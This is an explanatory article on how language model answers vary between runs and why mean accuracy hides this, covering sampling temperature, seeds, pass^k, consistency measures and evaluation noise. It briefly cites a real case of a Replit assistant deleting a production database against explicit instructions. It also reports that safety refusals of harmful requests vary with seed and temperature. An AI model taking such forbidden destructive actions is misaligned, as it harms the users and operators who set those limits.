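# Behavioral variance and mean accuracy as criteria for releasing language models

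## How a language model's answers vary, and what an average score leaves out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what is likely to come next. The same model can give different answers to the same request. Sometimes only the wording differs, but sometimes one answer is right and another is wrong. The usual measure of quality, an average score over a large set of test questions, leaves out most of this variation. A model that gets the same questions wrong every time can earn the same average as one that makes errors unpredictably. It is an open question how much this difference should matter when a company decides whether to release a model.

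### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model receives the user's request, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

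The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which only four words can follow "So long and thanks for": "all" with a probability of 44%, "the" with 33%, "your" with 15% and "that" with 8%. The model adds the word it picks to the text and predicts the next word from the result, so picking "your" instead of "all" changes the text that every later prediction is based on. One different word early on can therefore lead to a different answer.

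The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Given the same text and the same probabilities, it produces the same string every time. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers mostly avoid it in large models because the output tends to be generic and repetitive. The common alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. With plain sampling, any one odd, improbable token is unlikely to be drawn, but a vocabulary holds so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences.

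The temperature setting moves the draw towards one of these extremes. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before it calculates the probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which favours the leading token, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. The effect on the textbook's four words is as follows.

| Next word | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
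|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 95% | 59% | 44% | 27% |
| the | 5% | 32% | 33% | 26% |
| your | 0% | 7% | 15% | 24% |
| that | 0% | 2% | 8% | 23% |

As the temperature approaches 0 the probability of the leading token approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" has come to mean greedy decoding.

A second setting, the seed, controls the random draws without changing the probabilities. It is the number that a computer's random number generator starts from, and the same seed produces the same series of draws. Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, gives an example in which two requests to "say a random word", both with the seed 45, return "onomatopoeia".

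Neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of 0 guarantees identical answers in practice. Cohere cautions that updates to the model may invalidate a seed. Microsoft promises only a best effort on its own service, and says that some variation between identical requests with the same seed is still not uncommon. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, notes that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0. Some models also don't let customers change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 reject any request with a non-default temperature, and Anthropic applies the same restriction to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Customers therefore can't lower the temperature on these models to get steadier answers.

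### Two models that score 80%

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task. In the simplest case, a run scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of these scores is the model's mean accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right. Developers report this number in their announcements, and newspapers repeat it.

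Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them search the web, edit files or change database records. An agent works through a task in many steps. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Each step depends on the steps before it, so two runs of the same task can easily diverge.

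Suppose two models both have a mean accuracy of 80%. Model A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while Model B solves each task 80% of the time. A benchmark that runs each task once hardly distinguishes them, because Model A scores exactly 80% and Model B, tested on a thousand tasks, will usually score within two or three points of that. Only running the same tasks again reveals the difference, because Model A fails the same ones and Model B fails a different set.

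Suppose that an airline is choosing between them for refund requests. Staff reviewing Model A's failures might notice that they all involve partly used tickets, send those requests to a person, and leave the rest to the model. Model B's failures have no such pattern. Every request has a one-in-five chance of a wrong outcome, even one the model handled correctly yesterday, so the airline must check everything or accept random errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that consistency should be measured separately from accuracy for this reason, because debugging and guardrails are feasible only when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. They also argue that inconsistency can be unfair. If an agent approves a refund on only three attempts out of five, customers in the same circumstances get different treatment, and the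 company may face complaints and legal claims.

Model B, however, is the better choice when users can easily check its answers, for example by running tests on code. They can discard wrong answers and try again, and Model B will eventually solve every task. Model A fails a fifth of the tasks however many attempts it gets, so a passenger whose request is among them gets the same wrong answer every time.

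Model A's advantage also depends on its failures having something in common that a person could recognise beforehand, which is why the staff could isolate them. If the failures were scattered over the requests with no visible pattern, either model would have a four-in-five chance of answering a new request correctly. Model A would then be more convenient only for requests that come back in the same form, since one test of each would show whether it always answers that request correctly.

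*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a model's scores into two parts. Task variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and run variance arises because the model gives different answers to the same question. Models A and B have the same total variance, but all of A's is task variance and all of B's is run variance. Real models fall somewhere in between. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two agent benchmarks, with the temperature at 0 wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it again.

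### Where the variation comes from

A model can give different answers to what a user considers the same request for three reasons. Sampling picks each token partly by chance, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. Even at temperature 0, hardware and server load can change the answer, because they affect how calculations are grouped and ordered, which causes tiny rounding differences. Rewording the prompt can also change the answer, because the model receives a different sequence of tokens even if a person would see the same meaning.

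A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks. Overall accuracy typically changed only modestly between wordings, but models often switched between right and wrong answers on individual questions, with mismatch rates that reached more than 23%. The average changed little because the questions a model newly got right under a different wording largely offset those it newly got wrong.

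The same caution applies to studies that repeat a whole exam and compare the totals. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs of each combination of model and prompt on questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. The standard deviation of the score between runs was at most 0.583 percentage points. This is good evidence that the ranking of the models was not an accident of one run, but much weaker evidence that each question got the same answer every time, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel out on a long exam. Model B would also look fairly steady by this measure.

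### Variation, error and harm

A model can be perfectly consistent and wrong. The Scrum study notes that a model may misread a restrictive phrase in the same way on every run. But consistency is some evidence of correctness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a larger experiment with 8,000 runs, counted how many different sequences of actions an agent took on repeated attempts at the same task. Accuracy was between 82% and 87%, depending on the model, when an agent took at most two different sequences, and between 41% and 65% when it took four or more.

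On the hardest questions, a user who took consistent behaviour as a sign of a correct answer would usually have been misled. The study found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and the answer was wrong in 52 of them (85%). This is partly due to the definition of hard, which covered questions that the models on average got right less than 40% of the time.

Mean accuracy also leaves out how much damage a mistake does. It counts a coding agent's poor choice of variable name and its deletion of a customer database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Run variance does not measure such harm either. It would be zero for an agent that deleted the database on every run, and high for one that phrased a correct reply in fifty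 different ways.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are, but they keep the result out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide the case of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks may not include any of these rare failures, so a low count of severe failures can mean that the model is safe or that the test was too small.

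### Two questions about release

A release criterion is a test that a model must pass before deployment. The question is whether limits on variance or on rare severe failures should join mean accuracy as criteria, or even take priority over it. A model can meet one of these limits and break the other, so the choice between them matters. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay for general readers about their research, urge companies to consider requiring a minimum level of reliability before an agent leaves the test environment, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service. They also raise the objection that if a model is accurate enough, the unpredictability of its few remaining errors may not matter. They put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course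 to reach it.

Low unpredictability may not be a coherent goal for a general assistant. A program that tests software automatically needs the same output from the same input, while a person who asks for story ideas wants something new on the second request. A general assistant receives both kinds of request, sometimes from the same person. A call for less variation therefore needs to specify whether the wording, the facts, or the decision that a customer receives should stay fixed. Changing the temperature cannot separate these, because it acts on every token alike.

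The answers may also depend on who applies the test. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic decides once, for millions of users whose purposes it can only guess at. A customer such as the airline decides for one job and knows roughly what a wrong refund costs. It can run its own requests through the model several times before adopting it, and can decide whether an employee will review the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to a person but unacceptable when it works alone. The developer often cannot tell which way a customer will use it.

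## How variation is measured

Setting a limit on how much a model may vary requires a numerical measure of variation. For tasks with a right answer, testers can calculate several such measures from repeated runs of the same tasks. Different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Splitting the variance of a right-or-wrong score

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. If right runs score 1, wrong runs score 0, and the mean accuracy is m, then a share m of the runs lies at a distance of 1 − m from the mean, and the remaining share, 1 − m, lies at a distance of m. The total variance is m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m², which simplifies to m(1 − m). Every model with a mean accuracy of 80% therefore has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because the mean determines the total variance, only the way the total divides into parts provides further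 information.

The division depends on the per-task success rate, p, which is the probability that the model succeeds at one given task when it runs again and again. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, gives

total variance = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) over tasks.

The task variance is the variance of p between tasks, and the run variance is the average of p(1 − p). Model A's p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so p(1 − p) is always zero and all of the 0.16 is task variance. Model B's p is 0.8 on every task, so all of the 0.16 is run variance.

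Prompt variance appears only when the tester words each task in several ways. The success rate then depends on both the task and the wording, so the variance of p splits again into two parts. One exists because some tasks are harder than others under any wording. The other, the prompt variance, exists because the success rate on a single task differs between wordings.

A hypothetical Model C always solves a task under four of its five usual wordings and always fails under the fifth. Its mean accuracy is also 80%, and all of its variance of 0.16 is prompt variance. But if the tester picks one wording for each task and uses it in every run, Model C's results look the same as Model A's. The airline's staff would then search the failed requests for a common feature, such as partly used tickets, and find none.

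A tester who changes the wording but runs each version only once can mistake run variance for the effect of the wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to half of a model's variance to the prompt, but notes that this is an upper bound, because with one run per wording the figure also includes run variance. Separating all three parts of the variance takes several wordings and several runs of each.

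### Outcome consistency, pass@k and pass^k

Rabanser and colleagues convert run variance into a score between 0 and 1 called outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. This equals 1 minus four times the run variance. A task contributes 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the model solves it half the time. Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 0.6² = 0.36.

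The February 2026 preprint divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p). For right-or-wrong scores, these two quantities differ only by a constant factor, so every task with mixed results would get the same score, whether the model had solved it in three runs out of five or in four. The later version thanks several readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent, a task with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and a pass^k of pᵏ. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits the airline, because five customers with the same request all expect the right answer. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026),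 a pass^k far below pass@k suggests that an agent's success depends heavily on chance.

Wang found that the per-task success rates of real models roughly follow a U-shaped curve, with many tasks near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. The curve is a beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m, where m is the model's mean accuracy. Under this distribution, run variance is exactly half of the total variance. The last column of the table shows the values this distribution gives for a model with a mean accuracy of 80%.

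| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model on Wang's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Task variance | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Run variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Wang fitted the curve by pooling models of similar accuracy, so it is only a guide to any particular model. Still, it suggests that a model with an average accuracy of 80% would get five out of five on only about 61% of tasks.

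Outcome consistency and pass^k treat failure differently. A model that always fails every task has an outcome consistency of 1 and a pass^k of 0. Error-incoherence measures only errors, giving the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance rather than from a consistent mistake. Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. For a model with mean accuracy m, it cannot fall below (2m − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. A very accurate model therefore scores high however its few errors are spread, so differences in outcome consistency between models of different accuracy partly reflect accuracy.

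Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that the tester must compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall mean to the fifth power instead gives 0.33 for both models, which is right for B but far off for A. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when a shared condition shifts the runs' chances of success together, pass^k is never lower than the mean success rate to the power k. It recommends treating a large gap between the two as a warning that the runs are not independent. This can happen within a single task. If all five runs take place during an outage of the search tool, they tend to fail together, and when the tool is working well, they tend to succeed together. Five runs on one afternoon can therefore suggest a higher pass^5 than five runs spread over a month, even if the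 average success rate is the same.

Reading the measures together can show what kind of improvement a model has made. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding successful runs. Mean accuracy rose in all five settings, and went from 48% to 62% in banking support. But the difference in pass@5 was too small to separate from noise, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

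### What a few runs can show

Testers can't observe p directly and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs, which makes erratic models look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, Model B will solve about 33% of the tasks all five times by chance, and each of these tasks gets an outcome consistency of 1. Model B's expected score is its true value of 0.36 plus four times the variance of the estimated success rate (0.16/5), or about 0.49. Model A still scores 1, so the two models look more alike than they are.

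To remove the excess from a score based on K runs per task, the tester multiplies the score by K, subtracts 1 and divides by K − 1. For Model B, this gives (5 × 0.488 − 1)/4 = 0.36.

Pass^k has the same problem if the tester puts the observed success rate into pᵏ. With five runs per task, Model B's expected pass^5 comes out at 0.48 instead of 0.33. An unbiased method takes every possible group of k recorded runs and calculates the share of groups in which all the runs succeeded. If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.22. The simpler calculation, 0.8⁵, gives 0.33 because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, it amounts to drawing runs with replacement and can count the same successful run several times.

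*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper that introduced Thinkingbox, nevertheless reports the biased estimate, on the grounds that the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. This is a weak reason, because high values on other tasks offset those zeros, and the unbiased average over many tasks comes out right. The biased average stays too high however many tasks there are. The paper's 20 runs per task do reduce the bias, and would give a pass^5 of about 0.37 for Model B.

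Another common measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the task variance divided by the total variance. It is 1 for Model A, 0 for Model B and 0.5 on Wang's curve. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a study from the search company You.com. They ran each question 64 times on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation of 0.428 when they used two runs per question and 0.304 when they used all 64. With only two runs, chance can make a question look easier or harder than it is, which inflates the task variance. Wang subtracts this extra variance and shows that without the correction the estimates can be badly off, however many questions the test has. Mustahsan and colleagues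 do not make this correction, and omitting it would produce a drop of roughly the size they found between two runs and 64.

Their data also show that the choice of measure can change which model appears more consistent. By intraclass correlation, GPT-5 was far more consistent on the same 26 questions, with a value of 0.629, twice that of GPT-4o. But the variances they publish imply an outcome consistency of about 0.62 for GPT-5 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.2% for GPT-5. GPT-4o failed most questions nearly every time, which counts as consistent, but its few successes came largely by chance, which gives it a low intraclass correlation. A release rule based on outcome consistency alone would favour GPT-4o, even though it is almost useless for these questions.

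Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises, which seems too strict. With web search, GPT-5 scored 77% on their FRAMES questions and GPT-4o scored 64%, but the intraclass correlation was lower for GPT-5 (0.496) than for GPT-4o (0.735). They ran each of the 50 questions 64 times, so the gain on those questions is not in doubt. Anyone who builds GPT-5 into a larger system has to plan for less repeatable answers, but that doesn't affect whether the gain is real.

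Benchmarks often run each task only once, partly because this is the best way to use a fixed number of runs if only the mean matters. By the same study's calculation, when task variance is five times as large as run variance, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10 tasks. More runs of the same task cannot replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the mean. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. However, run variance cannot be measured with only one run per task.

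### Telling two models apart

Run variance makes it harder to tell which of two models is better, so it matters even to someone who cares only about mean accuracy. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 5.5 points. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is roughly twice its standard error, so one model must lead by about 11 points. Many announcements of new models report smaller gains.

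The tester can improve the comparison in two ways. One is to average many runs of each problem, which removes most of the run variance. The other is paired comparison, which takes the difference between the models' scores on each problem and averages those differences. The difficulty of a problem that is hard for both models then cancels out. Either method alone lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

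Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. The run variance of the difference (which Wang calls prediction noise) usually exceeded its task variance (data noise). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from rerunning the models. Averaging over runs is therefore often the most efficient way to detect a small improvement.

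This finding applies to the difference between two models. For a single model's scores, task variance was the larger part in most of the tests by Mustahsan and colleagues. Pairing removes much of the task variance, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, but it leaves the run variance of both models. The finding also depends on temperature. It generally held at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, but on CRUXEval, a test of whether models can predict what short programs do, task variance was larger at 0.2, while total variance stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers.

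Averaging over runs can also exaggerate a difference that users could remove themselves. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time. If users run each model many times and take the most common answer, both approach 100%. Similarly, a majority vote over five runs would raise Model B's accuracy from 80% to 94%, while Model A's would stay at 80%. But voting works only when users can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a number and hard for a letter to a customer.

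### Errors in the measuring process

Rerunning a model shows only the variation from factors that the tester lets vary. For example, many benchmarks use a second language model, the judge, to mark the answers, and the result can change with the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a framework called total evaluation error. The tester varies the test items, the prompt wording, the judge and the temperature, repeats each combination, and estimates how much each factor and each pair of factors contributes to the uncertainty of the final average.

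Messing applied it to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the study. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone and rerun noise each contributed less than 0.5%. Rerun noise was large for single responses, but it largely averages out over a whole benchmark. A safety score can therefore vary little between runs and still depend mostly on the judges.

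On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key and so no need for a judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. But Messing had left out one wording that did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Including that wording and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of prompt wording to 70%. The split therefore depends heavily on which prompts the tester accepts as versions of the same request.

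Ignoring these sources makes published margins of error too narrow. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data can make the problem worse, because the intervals shrink around the result of one particular setup. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the published intervals separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), none of the 16 pairs remained clearly separate.

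Judges can distort a measure of consistency too. If a judge marked 5% of runs wrongly at random, Model A would appear to have success rates of 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, and its outcome consistency would drop from 1 to 0.81. Mustahsan and colleagues used a model as judge without checking whether it gave the same verdict each time, and they counted runs that exceeded two minutes as failures. Some of the inconsistency they measured may therefore come from the judge or from slow connections rather than the agents.

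### Text, actions and cost

Many requests to an assistant have no single right answer, so testers have to compare the texts of its answers. One method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the embeddings of repeated answers shows how much the answers vary. However, two answers can have similar embeddings and still differ in a way that matters. "Your refund has been approved" and "Your refund has not been approved" may be close together because they share a subject and nearly all their words, while two versions of a correct reply may be farther apart because they differ in style.

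An alternative is to use a model trained to judge whether one statement contradicts or follows from another. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies this to agents by starting independent runs from the same point in a conversation and estimating how far their meanings diverge over the following turns. This is closer to what a customer cares about, but the result is only as good as the judging model, and the method may need retraining for a new subject. It also cannot distinguish an agent that always fails from one that always succeeds.

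For agents, testers can compare the sequences of actions as well. The simplest method is to count the different sequences. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences per ten runs. A count treats one extra search as a completely new sequence, however, so other measures grade the similarity. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses four:

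- whether the first actions match
- how far the sets of actions overlap
- how similar the proportions of each action are, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for runs with no action in common
- the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one

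The last two are also the measures that Rabanser and colleagues use. In both papers a score of 1 means full agreement.

Suppose that an airline's agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund. The table compares this run with four others.

| Second run | First action | Set of actions | Proportions | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, looks up the booking, issues the refund | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
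| Issues the refund, looks up the booking, checks the policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Does all three steps twice, so it pays two refunds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Does the same three steps, but refunds $500 in place of $50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping two harmless checks gets the same scores as paying before checking anything. The double refund scores better than the harmless swap on two of the measures, and the refund of the wrong amount gets full marks, because all four measures compare only the types of action, not details such as the amount. The measures are useful for auditing, where a fixed order of steps makes an agent's work easier to follow, but a high score is weak evidence that customers get the same result. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more consistent from run to run in the types of action they chose than in the order of those actions, and the variation in order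 could be harmless by itself.

Resource use can also vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. They measure this variation by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and convert it to a score that is 1 when resource use never changes and 0.37 when the standard deviation equals the mean. Dividing by the mean makes agents with different average resource use comparable, but an agent that wastes the same large amount on every run gets a perfect score. They include only successful runs so that failures do not distort the comparison. This excludes runs in which an agent works for an hour and then gives up, though customers may most want to predict the cost of those runs. The coefficient of variation also does not directly show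 how large the worst bills are, unlike conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

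## Variation from random sampling

Developers and customers can influence the random choice of tokens by setting the temperature and the seed, but neither setting makes a model's answers dependable. A fixed seed repeats one random result, and a low temperature favours the most probable token even when it is wrong.

### The temperature formula

If a model gives token i the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the software picks that token with the probability

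pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …),

where e is about 2.718 and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that an airline's assistant has written "Your refund request is" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| refused | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| incomplete | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "approved" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their scores divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature squares the ratio, and "approved" goes from 2.7 to 7.4 times as likely as "refused".

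Temperature does not affect how the tokens rank by probability. If the airline's rules require a refusal here, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves the chance of the right word, and at temperature 0 the assistant always approves the refund.

### How one token changes an answer

Even a small chance of sampling something other than the most probable token adds up over a long answer. If the most probable token has a 99% chance at every step, a 300-token run will choose it every time in only about 5% of cases. Two runs will therefore almost always differ somewhere. Most of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym, but some steer the text toward a particular conclusion. Once the assistant has written "approved", reasons for approval become more likely to follow than reasons for refusal. A token can also determine which file an agent opens or which tool it uses. The tool's output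 then becomes part of the text, so the two runs continue with different information.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* traced this process in 60,000 trajectories, the complete records of an agent's runs. The agents attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, each of which requires resolving a reported issue in real software and is checked by automated tests. The study combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses, and ran each combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at 0. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. With DeepSWE-preview on the simpler harness, the median position of the first different token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. Runs can still differ at temperature 0 because tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen.

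In one example, two runs at temperature 0 had the same task, which was to add a method to Django, a web programming framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched only one file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

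This shows how two runs can diverge, but not that the 94th token determined the outcome. Pairs of successful runs also diverge early, and the two Django runs differed in many later tokens. Isolating that token's effect would require starting many new runs from each of the two openings and comparing the success rates.

### Effects on scores and on individual tasks

In each of the study's twelve configurations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, but single runs ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, and a developer who ran it once could have published any score in that range. Results on individual tasks varied much more. The same agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

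The standard deviation between its runs was 1.5 points. If the tasks vary independently, this implies a run variance of about 0.11, or about half the total variance of 0.23. This share agrees with the curve Wang fitted to other benchmarks.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends choosing the number of runs according to the size of the improvement a tester wants to detect. At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points, and about 36 to have the same chance of detecting an improvement of 1 point. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement quadruples the runs. These figures account for variance between runs, but not for variance from the choice of tasks.

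Repeated runs can also separate models that have nearly the same accuracy. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 100 recent programming problems. They ran each problem five times, at a temperature of 0.3 for models that accept the setting, and compared the pass rate, which is mean accuracy, with retry-free coverage, which is pass^5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, 17.8 points, with a pass rate of 53.8% and coverage of 36.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same pass rate, 52.8%, but its coverage was 43.0%.

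Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a model's results can be more mixed when its accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. That cannot explain the difference between two models that both pass about half the time. However, the researchers required only Gemini 2.5 Flash to return its code in a special data format, which may have added to its failures. They also report that rankings can reverse between measures, as when GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini by 1.2 points on pass rate but lost by 2.5 on coverage. With 100 problems, neither difference is large enough to mean much.

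### Measurements on current models

Most of the models in these two studies are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer measurements show that strong models can be very consistent on tasks within their abilities and still vary on harder ones. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time and 6 never, so only 2 had mixed results. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), the same model attempted 29 game-development tasks three times each. It solved 18 at least once, but only 10 of those on every attempt.

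A cheaper model from the same family can solve nearly as many problems at least once but be much less reliable. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 25 solvable problems that each model attempted three times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 on every attempt. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once, but only 16 on all three attempts.

The leading models also differ from one another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on expert-written tasks, running each task five times and giving partial credit.

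| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |
| Average standard deviation within a task | 13.6 points | 7.3 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 therefore suits users who can check several attempts, while GPT-6 Astra suits users who need their first attempt to be right. Claude Fable 5.1 varied even more within tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Its total score was still the steadiest of all the models, at ±0.4 points, because the changes on individual tasks cancelled out.

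*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) found the same contrast in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Their pass rates had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points between runs, but two runs agreed on only 74% to 92% of individual tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. A simulated user and the judge also behaved differently between runs, so the models' own sampling accounts for only part of the disagreement.

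Results can vary even more on open-ended tasks. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) asked models to find the main themes in a set of customer comments and measured how much the list changed between runs, with 0 meaning no change. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.71. These numbers are not error rates, since two different lists can both be reasonable summaries. But a company that reruns the analysis every month could mistake random variation for a change in what its customers think.

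### Refusals of harmful requests

Safety tests often send each harmful request to a model once and record whether it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 such requests to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. Another model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed.

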